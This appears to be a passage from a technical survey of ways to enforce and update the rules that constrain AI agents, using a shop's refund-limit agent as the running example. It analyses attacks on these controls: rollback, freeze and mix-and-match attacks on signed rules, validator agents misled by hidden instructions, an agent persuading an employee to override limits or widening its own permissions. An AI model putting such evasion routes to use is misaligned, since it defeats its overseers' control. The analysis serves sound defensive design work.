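The designers leave it to policymakers to decide whether the rules are adequate. Critics of external enforcement respond that this leaves the hardest problem unsolved. *Think Before You Act* (2026) argues that rule engines achieve good compliance where their rules apply but cannot handle situations that the rule writers did not foresee. It proposes putting the rules into the agent's reasoning instead. In one of its tests, an agent declined to contact an unverified supplier although no rule covered that exact case, because it recognised the risk that a related rule addressed. This is an advantage, but an agent that interprets its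 rules can also misinterpret them or follow an attacker's instructions, as the agent in Palumbo and colleagues' test did when its only safeguard was a prompt instruction not to leak information.

Formal wording can also hide an unresolved question. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a program that derives an agent's duties from written rules. One duty was to "stop a person", which might mean warning, blocking or tackling them. The program had no way to decide between conflicting duties. Traffic rules can conflict too, such as when the only way to avoid an obstacle is to cross a solid line. A deterministic module will resolve such a conflict the same way every time, but someone has to choose the resolution in advance and reconsider it whenever a rule changes.

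Keeping the private key inside a chip prevents copying but not misuse. Cooper and colleagues list signing unauthorised or malicious code as a separate threat from key theft. In Governable AI, the chip signs any hash the terminal sends. The file is drafted on another computer and carried to the terminal, so the officials must make sure it is still the one they approved. Otherwise, an attacker who alters it on the way obtains a genuine signature. Requiring several signers helps only if each of them reads the final text.

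Collecting signatures offline also takes time, which is a problem when a dangerous fault requires a stricter limit the same night. Governable AI uses the same procedure to tighten and loosen rules. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) uses different ones. Loosening a rule requires two signatures and a new policy version. Either signatory can tighten a rule alone and immediately, but only through controls already in the signed policy, such as an adjustable ceiling. The justification given is that refusing an action creates no new security risk. This is reasonable for refunds, but in a car a lower limit on the steering angle could prevent the swerve that avoids a pedestrian.

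## The Update Framework: delivering signed rules that are also current

A rule set's signature stays valid after its signers replace the rules, so the signature doesn't show that the rules are current. Software distributors faced this problem before AI agents existed. Linux distributions deliver signed packages through mirrors, which are copies of the download server that outsiders often run. A dishonest mirror can offer an old, genuinely signed version of a program that has a known security hole. In *A Look in the Mirror*, Cappos and colleagues (2008) used false credentials to apply to run official mirrors for five distributions, and all five accepted the applications.

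The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for secure updates that guards against such mirrors. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues introduced it in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (2010), and an open-source project maintains its specification. The designers assumed that attackers would eventually steal some signing keys, so they limited the damage from any one stolen key. TUF can deliver files of any kind, including the refund agent's rules.

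### Four roles and one lowered limit

TUF divides signing among four roles. Each role has its own keys and signs its own file, which carries a version number and an expiry date.

- The targets role signs a list of the files to install, with the length and hash of each. It can delegate parts of this list to other signers.
- The snapshot role signs a list of the current version of every targets list.
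- The timestamp role signs a short file that names the current snapshot. It signs a new one often, perhaps every hour, and each expires soon.
- The root role signs the list of public keys for all four roles and the number of signatures each role needs. The enforcement kernel starts with a trusted copy of this file.

Suppose the shop's finance team signs the refund limit and its fraud team signs the rule on where refunds may go. On Monday, version 4 of the finance list sets the limit at $500, and version 2 of the fraud list allows refunds only to the card the customer paid with. At 14:00 on Tuesday, version 5 of the finance list lowers the limit to $200, and version 3 of the fraud list allows refunds to any account. Snapshot 11 lists Monday's versions, and snapshot 12 lists the new versions. Timestamp file 90, signed at 13:00 on Tuesday, names snapshot 11, and file 91, signed at 14:00, names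 snapshot 12. Each timestamp file is valid for 24 hours.

The kernel first looks for a newer root file. It then fetches, in order, the timestamp file, the snapshot that the timestamp file refers to, the two lists and the rules. It checks the signatures, version number and expiry date of every file except the rules, which it compares with the hashes in the lists.

If an attacker attempts a rollback by sending timestamp file 90 after the kernel has accepted file 91, the kernel rejects file 90 because its number is lower. Sending file 91 with snapshot 11 also fails, because file 91 lists snapshot 12. A newly installed kernel has no record of the highest numbers accepted, so it relies on the expiry dates alone.

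In a freeze attack, the attacker blocks everything signed after 13:00. The kernel does not detect the attack until timestamp file 90 expires at 13:00 on Wednesday. TUF thus limits how long a freeze can last but does not prevent it. If each timestamp file is valid for a period *L*, an attacker without the timestamp key can hide a change for at most *L*.

An attacker can also combine files from different releases, which is called a mix-and-match attack. Combining Monday's limit with Tuesday's rule on accounts would let the agent send $500 to any account, which neither release allowed. Both lists have genuine signatures, but the kernel rejects the combination because snapshot 12 requires version 5 of the finance list.

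### Stolen and lost keys

The timestamp key is the easiest to steal, because it has to be on a connected machine to sign every hour. A thief with only this key can keep confirming snapshot 11 as current, which prolongs the freeze until the snapshot expires. The thief cannot write new rules. Raising the limit to $50,000 would also require the snapshot key and the finance team's key.

The root keys can replace all the others, so their holders keep them offline and sign jointly. A role that has *n* keys and needs *t* signatures withstands the theft of *t* − 1 keys and the loss of *n* − *t*. If a role needs three signatures from five keys, for example, the holders can still sign after losing two.

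To cancel a stolen key, the root holders sign a new root file that leaves it out. The kernel accepts the new file only with enough signatures from both the old root keys and the new ones. It must also go through every intermediate version in order, which lets it catch up even after being switched off for a year. In Governable AI, by contrast, the public key for checking rules is part of the enforcement module, so replacing the key requires a new module.

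Because the kernel rejects files with lower version numbers, a thief with the timestamp key could block genuine updates. If the thief signed a file numbered one billion, the kernel would reject the genuine number 92 as too old. TUF's specification calls this a fast-forward attack. To recover from it, the kernel deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files whenever a new root file replaces the timestamp or snapshot keys, so it no longer compares new files with the old numbers. This briefly weakens its protection against a rollback, but without it the kernel would keep rejecting genuine files.

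A software updater that finds an expired TUF file aborts the update and reports a possible freeze attack, while installed programs keep running. TUF does not specify what an enforcement kernel should do once its current rules expire, so the kernel's designer has to decide whether the refund agent may keep working.

### What Open Policy Agent checks

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a widely used open-source program that evaluates rules for other software. It regularly requests a bundle, an archive of policy and data files, from a server. According to OPA's documentation, the publisher can include a signature that covers the hash of every file in the bundle. OPA checks the signature with a public key that the administrator has configured separately, and compares each file with its hash. If verification fails, OPA reports the error and keeps using the bundle it already has.

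These checks show where a bundle came from and that nobody has altered it, but not how old it is. A bundle can include a revision, but the documentation defines this as a string that identifies the bundle and doesn't require it to increase. The documented signature format has no expiry date either. An attacker who controls the bundle server could serve last week's signed bundle with the $500 limit, and OPA would activate it. Preventing this kind of rollback requires adding something to OPA.

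When a download fails, OPA keeps retrying and applies the old rules until a download succeeds. If OPA restarts while the server is unreachable, it has no rules unless the administrator has configured it to keep a copy on disk. Without rules, it returns no decision, and the program that queried it must treat the missing decision as a refusal.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that controls a company's use of language models from several suppliers and behaves similarly. A failed reload leaves the last good revision in force, and a policy engine whose first bundle does not compile will not serve requests. The gateway also shows administrators the saved and enforced revisions separately, so they can see whether a change has taken effect.

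*Beyond Centralized Policy Decision Points* (2026) describes SPEAR-Q, a system that checks the version, signature, issuer and hash of each policy update. Accepting an update and activating it are separate steps, and the old policy stays in force until activation. Each node reports which version it holds.

When permissions change, a system that relies on an old copy of its rules can take actions that are now forbidden. In a test in *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), a system took a forbidden action in 120 of 240 cases when it used a cached policy, and in 1 of 240 when it reread the current policy first. The test was built around policy changes, so the figures do not measure how often stale rules cause harm in ordinary use.

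### AgentKernel: a ceiling on what any policy can grant

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, limit the damage a wrong or outdated policy can do. Their design for an agent operating system has a central service, the Global Agent Registry, which signs an identity card for each agent. The card sets a ceiling, the largest set of permissions the agent may ever hold. On the agent's own machine, a local kernel works out the permissions in force as

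*S*<sub>eff</sub> = *S*<sub>dev</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>ops</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>ctx</sub>,

the permissions that the developer's declaration, the operator's policy and the current context all allow. An operator can therefore tighten the rules locally, but can loosen them only up to the ceiling. If the refund agent's card allows $500, a thief with the owner's password could raise the limit from $200 to $500 but not to $50,000. The same thief could replay an old policy with a $500 limit, since that policy is still within the ceiling.

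Raising the ceiling itself requires a new card. *InterSAGE* (2026) describes this procedure for a registry of the same name and similar design. The registry verifies the developer's signature, checks that the requested permissions are within the maximum the developer declared, and ties the card to an identified human operator. The agent's kernel then caches the signed card locally.

The card can itself become a stale permission. The operator or the registry's administrator can revoke it, which also revokes the cards of any agents to which its holder has delegated work. But a revoked card still has a valid signature. Other machines can recognise the revocation only with recent information from the registry, so an attacker who blocks that information can keep the card in use until it expires. InterSAGE defines the registry's signature as covering the agent's identifier, public key and ceiling,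 but no version number that would show which of two cards is newer.

The registry's signing key is also a single point of trust. Anyone who stole it could forge a card for any agent, which Zou and colleagues say would be catastrophic for the identity system. They raise the possibility of requiring several signatures, as TUF does for its root role, but leave this to future work. They have not yet measured the system's performance or security under realistic workloads.

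### Returning to earlier rules without reviving old permissions

An owner can legitimately return to earlier rules. If the $200 limit turns out to be a mistake, she may want the $500 limit back, and the kernel must be able to distinguish her decision from an attacker's replay of the old file. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) sets out a procedure for this as part of its AAM/5C model, a design for company systems that run many agents.

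In this model, either of two signatories can tighten a rule alone, but loosening one requires both signatures in advance and a new epoch. One signatory is responsible for business objectives and the other for auditing the policies. After an immediate tightening, a policy engineer writes the change into a new policy, which both sign. One signatory could therefore set the refund limit to zero at once, but restoring it would require both. This protects the shop's money but lets a single mistaken or malicious signatory stop all refunds.

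Each permission issued under a policy carries an epoch *e*. The enforcement point stores a minimum epoch *m* and rejects any permission with *e* below *m*. An administrator can raise *m* to revoke all permissions with epochs below the new minimum at once, including copies that nobody has tracked down.

Suppose the refund limit is $500 in epoch 7, and the kernel approves a $450 refund to a customer the shop later identifies as a fraudster. The shop lowers the limit to $200 in epoch 8 and sets *m* = 8, which invalidates that approval. A week later, the owner decides to restore the $500 limit. If she reinstalls the epoch 7 policy, the kernel rejects it because 7 is less than 8. She could lower *m* to 7, but then every unexpired approval from epoch 7 would pass the check again, including the one for the fraudster's refund.

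Goujon solves this by publishing the old content under a new number. The $500 limit returns as epoch 9, and the owner sets *m* = 9. The rule is the same as in epoch 7, but approvals from epochs 7 and 8 stay invalid. Honest customers with pending refunds need new approvals, so the shop has to review those cases again.

This works only if each enforcement point receives the new minimum. Goujon identifies the delay in spreading it as the critical quantity to measure. He also requires an enforcement point to refuse actions when its revocation information is older than a fixed limit. His model is a conceptual proposal, and he reports no measurements of it.

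### Rules that expire inside AI chips

The shop's owner wants the new limit to arrive, but when states agree on rules for AI development, such as a limit on the computation used to train a model, the owner of a data centre may prefer that new rules never reach its chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding a small processor that monitors an AI chip's work and can block it, inside an enclosure that reveals or resists tampering.

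Petrie and Aarne publish a short program for approving updates. It computes the hash of the update, counts valid signatures from different authorised signers, and accepts the update once there are enough. The program does not compare versions, so on its own it would accept an old update again. The design prevents this separately, with a stored version number that the processor will not go below.

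That protection keeps a chip from returning to old rules, but does not make its owner install new ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a regularly renewed licence that specifies the oldest permitted version of the rules. A chip without a valid licence, or with rules older than that version, stops working. Someone can deliver the licence by hand, so the chip needs no internet connection. If licences last three months, an owner can ignore new rules for up to three months. The chip also needs a reliable clock, because if it counts operating cycles instead, an owner could leave it idle and save the remaining cycles for later.

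*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic scheme in which the approvers, who are major states or groups of states, must all sign any new rules. Each rule set expires after a period such as three months. If the approvers cannot agree on a replacement, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

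Unanimity prevents one group of states from writing rules that disadvantage another. It also lets the approver most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules can become. Requiring unanimity for extensions would give each approver even more power, because any of them could shut down every chip by refusing to sign. A state that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse in order to disable everyone else's.

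Allowing one approver to extend the rules creates the opposite problem. Suppose all the approvers sign stricter rules, but one secretly signs an extension of the old rules for its own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that the stricter rules exist. This is a freeze attack with genuine signatures, and the expiry date cannot stop it.

The number of signatures needed for an extension determines the balance between these risks. If there are *n* approvers and an extension needs *k* signatures, *k* of them can secretly keep old rules in force, and *n* − *k* + 1 can block an extension by refusing to sign. The two numbers add up to *n* + 1. With five approvers and *k* = 3, either abuse takes three of them. Raising *k* to 4 means a secret extension takes four approvers, but two can then force a shutdown.

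Aarne and Petrie consider ways to avoid this trade-off. Chips could prove remotely which version they run, but a state could claim that some of its chips were lost in transit and use them in a hidden data centre. Each approver could keep their signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of this device to further research.

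They also discuss rules that can only become more permissive, the reverse of Landlock, where a program can only restrict itself further. Chip owners would then have no reason to resist updates. But the first rules would have to be very strict, because nobody could add a restriction after discovering a new danger.

### What to do when the rules expire

The shop has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose it signs a new timestamp file every *r* hours, and each file is valid for *L* hours. An attacker who blocks the connection can hide a lower refund limit for up to *L* hours. If the connection fails by accident, a kernel that stops the agent when the file expires will do so between *L* − *r* and *L* hours later. With *L* = 24 and *r* = 1, the agent can work through a 23-hour outage, but it may also pay refunds under a withdrawn limit for up to 24 hours. Shortening *L* to two hours cuts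 that exposure to two hours, but a two-hour outage then stops all refunds. The 60-second interval in Sharma's hospital design favours current rules even more strongly.

When the rules expire, the kernel cannot distinguish an attack from a broken cable, or determine whether the shop has tightened the rules, loosened them or left them unchanged. Continuing under the old rules is harmless if the shop has raised the refund limit, but lets the agent overpay if the shop has lowered it. Stopping avoids overpayment, but lets anyone who can cut the connection stop the refunds.

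Goujon lets the central policy engine approve a short-lived permission in advance for low-risk and moderate-risk actions. A separate service issues the permission, and the enforcement point can check it locally while the engine is down. Actions with serious consequences, including those with financial effects, always need a fresh decision, so an outage blocks them. The shop's refunds would probably belong to this group.

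Alternatively, a stricter set of rules could apply after expiry. Aarne and Petrie call this a baseline ruleset and suggest that it could permit small computations while blocking the development of advanced AI. Disagreement among the approvers would then be less disruptive, and the procedure for extensions might become unnecessary. But they expect such a baseline to be very difficult to build into early versions. Petrie and Aarne add that nobody can repair a security flaw in a permanent fallback without the cooperation of the chips' users.

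For the refund agent, the fallback might allow refunds of up to $20 to the original card and send larger ones to staff. An attacker who cut the connection could then get only refunds that the last known rules allowed. But if the missed update was a complete stop on refunds, even a $20 payment would violate it. The shop would have to decide in advance how much it is willing to lose this way, and cap the total the agent can pay out while disconnected.

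## Aegis: sealed rules that a quorum may amend

In Aegis, a panel of five AI agents decides whether to authorise new rules, whereas in Governable AI and TUF people hold the keys that authorise them. Aegis shuts the governed system down if the rules change in any other way. *Cryptographic Runtime Governance for Autonomous AI Systems* (Mazzocchetti, 2026) describes the design and some tests of it. Mazzocchetti founded SPQR Technologies, the company behind Aegis, and owns the related intellectual property.

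### Sealing the rules at first start

People write the rules, and Aegis seals them when the system first starts. The seal binds the rules to the hardware's identity and the public key of the authority that founded the system. The system will not run without a valid seal, so replacing the refund agent's rule file or moving the agent to another machine should invalidate the seal and stop the agent.

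Three components work while the agent runs:

- The verifier compares the hash of the active rules with the sealed hash, and evaluates each output the agent proposes.
- The kernel controls the only path by which outputs leave the system. It releases an output only if a valid proof of compliance comes with it.
- The log records each decision along with the hash of the rules that applied. Every entry also contains a hash that depends on the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain.

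The log thus shows which rules governed each action, written *v*(*i*) in the refund example. A hash identifies a rule set but does not show which of two is newer, so Aegis relies on the order of its chained records to expose a rollback.

Someone who controls an entire chained log can alter an entry and recompute all the later hashes. Aegis can make this detectable by copying hashes to public stores outside the machine. *KYA* (2026) describes another system for governing agents, with a simpler log protected by a secret key that the operator holds. According to the paper, a single key is easier to manage, but Aegis's proofs let several parties verify the record.

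Mazzocchetti assumes that attackers may gain access to the machine's memory and files. Such an attacker might alter the verifier so that it accepts any rules. Mazzocchetti leaves a hardware check like the one in Governable AI to future work, so Aegis probably does not yet meet Anderson's requirement that the monitor be tamper-proof.

### The proofs of compliance

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In Aegis, the statement is that an output complied with the sealed rules, so an auditor can check compliance without seeing the model's internals. Aegis uses zk-STARKs, a type of proof that a computation ran correctly. According to Facebook's *Open sourcing Winterfell* (2021), these proofs take only milliseconds to check, however long the computation was.

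Such a proof would show that the rule-checking program accepted an output, not that the rules were sensible or that the facts given to the program were true. If the refund agent reported a $900 payment as $90, the program could correctly determine that $90 is within the limit.

The published evidence for the proofs is thin. In the log excerpt that Mazzocchetti prints, the value of a field labelled as a proof begins with 08302cbe. *Lex Veritas* (Mazzocchetti, 2025), an earlier paper on Aegis, lists a file called `latest_verification.yaml` whose hash appears to be the same value. A hash can identify a proof stored elsewhere, but an auditor cannot verify compliance from the hash alone.

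The proof engine is a modified copy of Winterfell, Facebook's open-source software for zk-STARKs. According to Winterfell's documentation, the original software is an unaudited research project, is not ready for production use, and does not yet provide perfect zero-knowledge. Its proofs may therefore leak something about the data they are meant to hide. Mazzocchetti may have fixed these problems in his version, but he has not released the code.

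### An amendment, step by step

Suppose the shop's owner wants to lower the refund limit from $500 to $200. In Aegis, the change takes four steps:

1. At least three of the five validator agents approve the new rules and sign them.
2. Aegis repeats the sealing, which binds the new rules to the hardware and the founding key.
3. Aegis publishes the new hash, so outsiders can see that the rules have changed.
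4. The verifier checks the new rules and the new seal. Only then does the agent resume work.

On a single machine, the pause makes the switch clean, so outputs that reach the kernel before it fall under the $500 limit and later ones fall under the $200 limit. Like Governable AI, Aegis has no step for recalling a payment that the kernel has already released. A refund still waiting inside the system would have a proof that refers to the old hash, so it would presumably need a new proof.

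If a shop runs ten agents on ten machines, Aegis has to reseal all ten, because each seal includes the identity of one machine. Some agents may then resume under the new limit while others still apply the old one. Mazzocchetti acknowledges that the voting procedure assumes partly trustworthy communication and that hostile or unreliable networks remain a problem.

It is also unclear whether the owner may change the limit at all. A table in Mazzocchetti's paper lists the rule layer among the parts that nobody can change after the first start, but the text lets the quorum amend it. Mazzocchetti's earlier paper, *Lex Fiducia*, has the same table and a similar conflict. One section sets out the conditions for amending the rules, while a later one calls the rules immutable and lets the quorum change only the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

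"Immutable" probably means that nobody can change the rules alone or in secret, but anyone building the system would need to know for certain. The table lists "operational thresholds" among the parts that the quorum may change, and a refund limit could count as either a threshold or a rule. If it is a rule, then on a strict reading of the table the shop could never change it. The table also lists the kernel's enforcement logic as immutable, which leaves no obvious way to fix a bug in it without starting a new system.

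### Validators that are AI agents

People write the original rules of an Aegis system. *Lex Incipit*, a paper on the political doctrine behind Aegis, also requires bodies made up of people to authorise a restart after tampering. The shop therefore needs human approval to resume work after tampering, but the four steps for changing its refund limit do not require a person's approval.

AI validators could respond within seconds at any hour, which would help an owner who needs to lower a limit at night. But if the refund agent can influence the text of a proposed amendment, it might mislead the validators with the kind of hidden instructions that attackers use against agents. Five validators offer little more protection than one if they all run on the same model, because a text that deceives one will probably deceive the others.

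### How many validators must agree

Mazzocchetti assumes that one of the five validators may be faulty. The following calculation, which he does not carry out, shows that three approvals are too few under that assumption.

Let *n* be the number of validators and *q* the number who must approve. Any two groups of *q* validators share at least 2*q* − *n* members, because the groups have 2*q* places in total and only *n* validators to fill them. With *n* = 5 and *q* = 3, two groups may share only one validator.

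Suppose there are five validators, A, B, C, D and E, and two proposals to replace the same $500 limit, one with $200 and the other with $1,000. A, B and C approve the first, while C, D and E approve the second. Only C is faulty, because it approved both. Each proposal now has three genuine signatures, so one of the shop's machines could install the $200 limit and another the $1,000 limit.

To prevent this, any two groups large enough to pass an amendment must share at least one validator that works correctly. If up to *f* validators may be faulty, the condition is

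2*q* − *n* ≥ *f* + 1.

With *n* = 5 and *f* = 1, *q* must be at least 3.5, so an amendment needs four approvals. Any two groups of four validators share at least three members, and at least two of these work correctly. A correct validator never approves two replacements for the same rules, so at most one of two competing replacements can pass. This requires each validator to keep a reliable record of what it has already approved.

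A quorum of four can still pass amendments if the faulty validator refuses to respond. It would also prevent conflicting amendments if two validators were faulty, but those two could block every change. With a quorum of three, blocking takes three validators. Mazzocchetti shows a session in which three validators approved a decision and one withdrew from the case, a decision that would have failed under a quorum of four.

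A higher quorum therefore protects the rules better but makes mistakes harder to correct. The calculation also assumes that at most one validator is faulty. If all five share a model and a single text fools them all, *f* is 5 and no quorum can protect the rules.

### What the tests measured

In 100 trials, Mazzocchetti changed the hash of the active rules while the system was running. The verifier detected the mismatch, the proof failed and the kernel shut the system down. Verification took a median of 238 milliseconds.

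Every change in these trials was unauthorised, so a system that shut down after any change, even one that all five validators had approved, would also have passed. Mazzocchetti, in a technical preprint also called *Lex Incipit*, reports earlier tests with the same limitation. In those tests, the system shut down when its active rules were altered, rejected a corrupted rule set and blocked an unauthorised update. The preprint reports that the system detected every unauthorised change, but does not describe an attempt at an authorised one.

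So nobody has published measurements of the procedure the shop would use to lower its limit. It is not known how long the validators take to agree, how long resealing pauses the agent, or whether a refund waiting at that moment is checked again.

A second experiment compared an agent under Aegis with an ungoverned agent on matched tasks, some of which invited rule-breaking. Over five runs, the governed agent's published behaviour stayed within the rules in 98.2% of episodes, compared with 65.7% for the ungoverned agent. Aegis blocked publication in 12.3% of episodes. After a disturbance, the governed agent took an average of 2.3 episodes to return to stable, compliant operation, while the ungoverned agent took 7.1.

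Blocking alone cannot explain the difference in compliance. The ungoverned agent broke the rules in 34.3% of episodes. If the governed agent had proposed the same actions, blocking 12.3% would still have left at least 22% breaking them, but only 1.8% did. The two agents must have differed in other ways. Mazzocchetti describes the ungoverned one as stateless, meaning it kept no memory between steps, so the comparison does not separate the effect of memory from that of enforcement.

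The 1.8% is also hard to reconcile with the claim in *Lex Fiducia* that forbidden actions are structurally impossible. Either the kernel released some forbidden outputs, or the scoring applied the rules differently from the kernel. The results do not show how many of the blocked actions were legitimate.

Aegis added a median of 9.4 milliseconds to each publication, which Mazzocchetti attributes to generating and checking the proof. This is fast compared with Winterfell's benchmarks. For a chain of 1,024 hash calculations, Winterfell took 100 milliseconds to record the calculation, 40 to generate the proof on an eight-core processor, and 2 to 6 to check it. *Scalable Zero Knowledge with no Trusted Setup* also identifies generating the proof as the main bottleneck.

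In Aegis, by contrast, generating and checking a proof together took 9.4 milliseconds in ordinary use, while verification alone took 238 milliseconds in the tampering trials. The first figure may be low because checking a refund limit needs a much shorter calculation than Winterfell's benchmark, and the second may be high because it covers more than the check of one proof. Outsiders would need the code to confirm either explanation.

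Mazzocchetti acknowledges that he ran all the tests internally and that independent replication would strengthen the results. He has not released the full source code because parts of it are proprietary. The tests do not establish how Aegis performs against a wide range of hostile prompts or when the network or validators fail. He also accepts that validators could collude or that an institution could capture them, and that turning contested norms into rules a machine can check remains difficult.

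### Shutdown without appeal

When the verifier confirms a breach, Aegis stops the system, seals the log and sends a signed shutdown certificate to all validators. Mazzocchetti writes that there is no appeal and that no administrator can intervene.

This strictness makes sense because an override is another way to change what the agent may do. An attacker with a stolen administrator's password would use it, and an agent that had talked an employee into helping might too. Once someone has altered the active rules, the kernel can no longer rely on them, and the intruder may have changed other things. For the refund agent, stopping does little harm at first, since customers can usually wait a few hours for their money.

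But automatic shutdown also gives attackers a way to stop the system. Mazzocchetti assumes that attackers may have access to the system's files. Such an attacker may be unable to raise the refund limit, but could stop all refunds by changing one character in the rule file. A damaged disk could have the same effect. In *Lex Veritas*, the system shuts down after several failed checks. This helps if the first failure was a temporary error in reading the file, but not if the file itself is damaged.

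The seal also protects mistakes in the rules. Suppose someone enters a limit of $5,000 instead of $500 before the first start. The hash matches, so the verifier raises no alarm, and the kernel enforces the $5,000 limit. The owner can't correct it until three validators agree. Her fastest remedy might be to damage the rule file so that Aegis shuts the agent down.

Restarting the agent could then be slow. *Lex Veritas* requires a new seal first, and the doctrinal paper requires approval from human bodies. *Lex Fiducia* describes the shutdown as irreversible.

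Mazzocchetti concedes part of the objection. The doctrinal paper notes that rigid constitutions have led institutions to fail when conditions changed faster than the constitutions could be amended. *Lex Veritas* accepts that fixed rules could be a problem in a humanitarian emergency, and suggests overrides at several levels, each leaving a record for auditors. The 2026 paper, however, permits no override of the verifier.

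Some of the conflict disappears if the system treats a bad update differently from a change to the active rules. When a corrupted rule set arrives through the proper channel, the active rules are still intact, so the kernel can reject the update and keep working, as Open Policy Agent does and as Aegis apparently did in the earlier tests. A shutdown is easier to justify when the active rules have changed, because something has already got past the system's defences.

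The owner's typing error needs a different remedy, an override that can only tighten the rules, like the one in Goujon's model. The owner could then set the refund limit to zero at once, but any increase would still need the validators' approval. An attacker who stole her password could also stop the refunds, but an attacker with access to the rule file in Aegis can already do that.

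## The Unfireable Safety Kernel: fixed decision code and a changeable rule store

Mazzocchetti's papers leave it unclear whether the shop's owner may change a refund limit in Aegis. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, June 2026) presents a design, with proofs and tests, that separates more clearly what can change from what cannot. The kernel's decision code cannot change after it is compiled, and the rules that have to change are in a second program. Dobrin and Chmiel work at ARYA Labs, which uses the kernel to govern a self-improving AI system, and they have released the code.

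### Four requirements

Dobrin and Chmiel set four requirements for a check that the agent cannot reach:

- The kernel runs in a separate process. The agent can send it requests but cannot write to its code, settings, decision logic or stored data.
- Every consequential action passes through the kernel before it takes effect, and the agent has no other path to the action.
- If the kernel is unreachable, reports an error or returns an answer with an invalid signature, the system refuses the action.
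- Every permitted action leaves an entry in a signed log that outsiders can verify. One of the signing keys stays with the operator, the person or firm that runs the agent, and the kernel never holds it.

The first two match Anderson's requirements that a monitor be tamper-proof and always invoked. The list omits his third requirement, that the monitor be small enough to analyze completely.

To meet the second requirement, the design places four checkpoints in front of the kernel: at the network gateway, in the web application, at the point where each tool is called, and in the library that contacts the kernel. Any of them can refuse an action. The build fails if any checkpoint is missing, and a background program looks for permitted actions that skipped one. The last two checkpoints probably run alongside the agent's code, so the network layout is the main safeguard against the agent taking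 another path. Dobrin and Chmiel assume that the operator sets up and protects that network correctly.

### No kernel, no agent

A check that fails open allows every action when it breaks down. If the refund agent could keep paying while the kernel was down, anyone able to crash the kernel could remove the limit. Dobrin and Chmiel therefore make the agent depend on the kernel, so that disabling the kernel also disables the agent. The agent will not start unless it can reach the kernel, and it stops taking consequential actions if it loses contact for longer than a set tolerance.

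The library that contacts the kernel has a circuit breaker. After repeated failures, the breaker opens and refuses requests without waiting for the kernel. After a pause, it lets one trial request through and closes again if the kernel responds.

As a result, an attacker can stop all refunds by overloading the kernel. Dobrin and Chmiel leave that risk to the operator and have not yet measured how much traffic the kernel can handle before it starts refusing requests.

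Failing closed also does not protect against stale rules. A kernel still using last week's $500 limit is reachable and signs its answers correctly, so none of these safeguards stops the agent.

### Changing a rule

The kernel accepts requests at a set of addresses, called routes, that engineers fix at compilation. No request can add a route, so an agent cannot make the kernel accept a new kind of request. To add a route, the operator must compile and install a new kernel.

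Some rules have to change more often than that. The paper's example is the list of modules, or files of program code, that a worker process may load. Such rules sit in a separate Python program, the rule store, which the kernel reaches over a local connection. The kernel checks each request for a change before passing it on:

- The caller must have a worker role.
- Paths in the request may contain only permitted characters.
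- The request may contain only a limited number of patterns, each of limited length. A pattern is a short formula that describes many texts at once, so `refund_.*` matches every name that begins with `refund_`.
- The patterns must not be too complex. The kernel screens out those that look likely to take extremely long to match, and the compiled patterns may occupy at most 10 MiB.

These limits stop a change from stalling the rule store, but they don't restrict what the new rules allow. If the store held the refund limit and someone typed $50,000 instead of $500, the change request would pass them all.

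The first limit is also puzzling, because in the paper's example the workers are the programs that the rules restrict. Dobrin and Chmiel do not say who holds a worker's key or whether a person must approve a change. They refer elsewhere to an operator signing a policy, but they do not mention a signature when they describe rule changes. If the agent's own process held a worker's key, the agent could widen its permissions through the proper procedure.

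An empty set of patterns is a further hazard, because the rule store takes it to mean "allow everything for this path". Suppose each pattern lists something the agent may do, as the example of permitted modules suggests. Let *L*(*p*) be the set of names that pattern *p* matches. The names allowed under patterns *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are then

*A*(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) = *L*(*p*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*p*ₙ) for *n* ≥ 1,

but with no patterns at all, *A* is the set of every possible name. An owner who deletes patterns one at a time tightens the rules with each deletion until the last, which removes every restriction. She might make that deletion precisely because she wanted to withdraw the agent's last permission.

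Dobrin and Chmiel treat installing an empty rule set as a privileged operation, subject to the same limits. But an empty set always passes limits on length, number and complexity, so the only remaining safeguard is the check on the caller's role. It would be safer for an empty set to allow nothing, with a separate, explicit command for allowing everything.

The paper does not say when a change takes effect. The documentation for Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane*, a platform that governs agents' access to data, does warn that changes reach the enforcement points asynchronously, so saving a rule does not guarantee that it is enforced.

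The paper also does not explain what happens to permissions the kernel has already granted. The kernel issues each one as a signed token with an expiry time and a number that prevents reuse. As described, the token does not include a policy version. If the kernel issued a token for the $350 refund at 13:59 and the owner lowered the limit at 14:00, the token would presumably stay valid until it expired. A short lifetime would limit the damage, but Dobrin and Chmiel do not say how long tokens last.

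Anderson's standard applies to the rule store as well as to the kernel. Dobrin and Chmiel chose Rust for the kernel partly because a running Python program can replace parts of its own code, while a compiled Rust program has no comparable way to do this. But the rule store is in Python. It runs outside the agent's process, which helps, but it lacks the advantages they claim for Rust.

### What an auditor needs to recompute a decision

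The checkpoints offer no protection if the kernel is compromised and approves everything. Dobrin and Chmiel address this with a transparency log. They take the idea from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that lets outsiders notice when someone issues a false certificate for a website.

Such a log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. With four entries *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the root is

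*H*( *H*(*H*(*a*) ‖ *H*(*b*)) ‖ *H*(*H*(*c*) ‖ *H*(*d*)) ).

To show an auditor that *c* is in the log, the log's keeper supplies *H*(*d*) and the combined hash of *a* and *b*. The auditor computes the root from *c* and these hashes, then compares it with the signed root. For a log of a million entries, this proof needs only about 20 hashes. Deleting or changing an entry changes the root, so an auditor who has kept an earlier root will notice.

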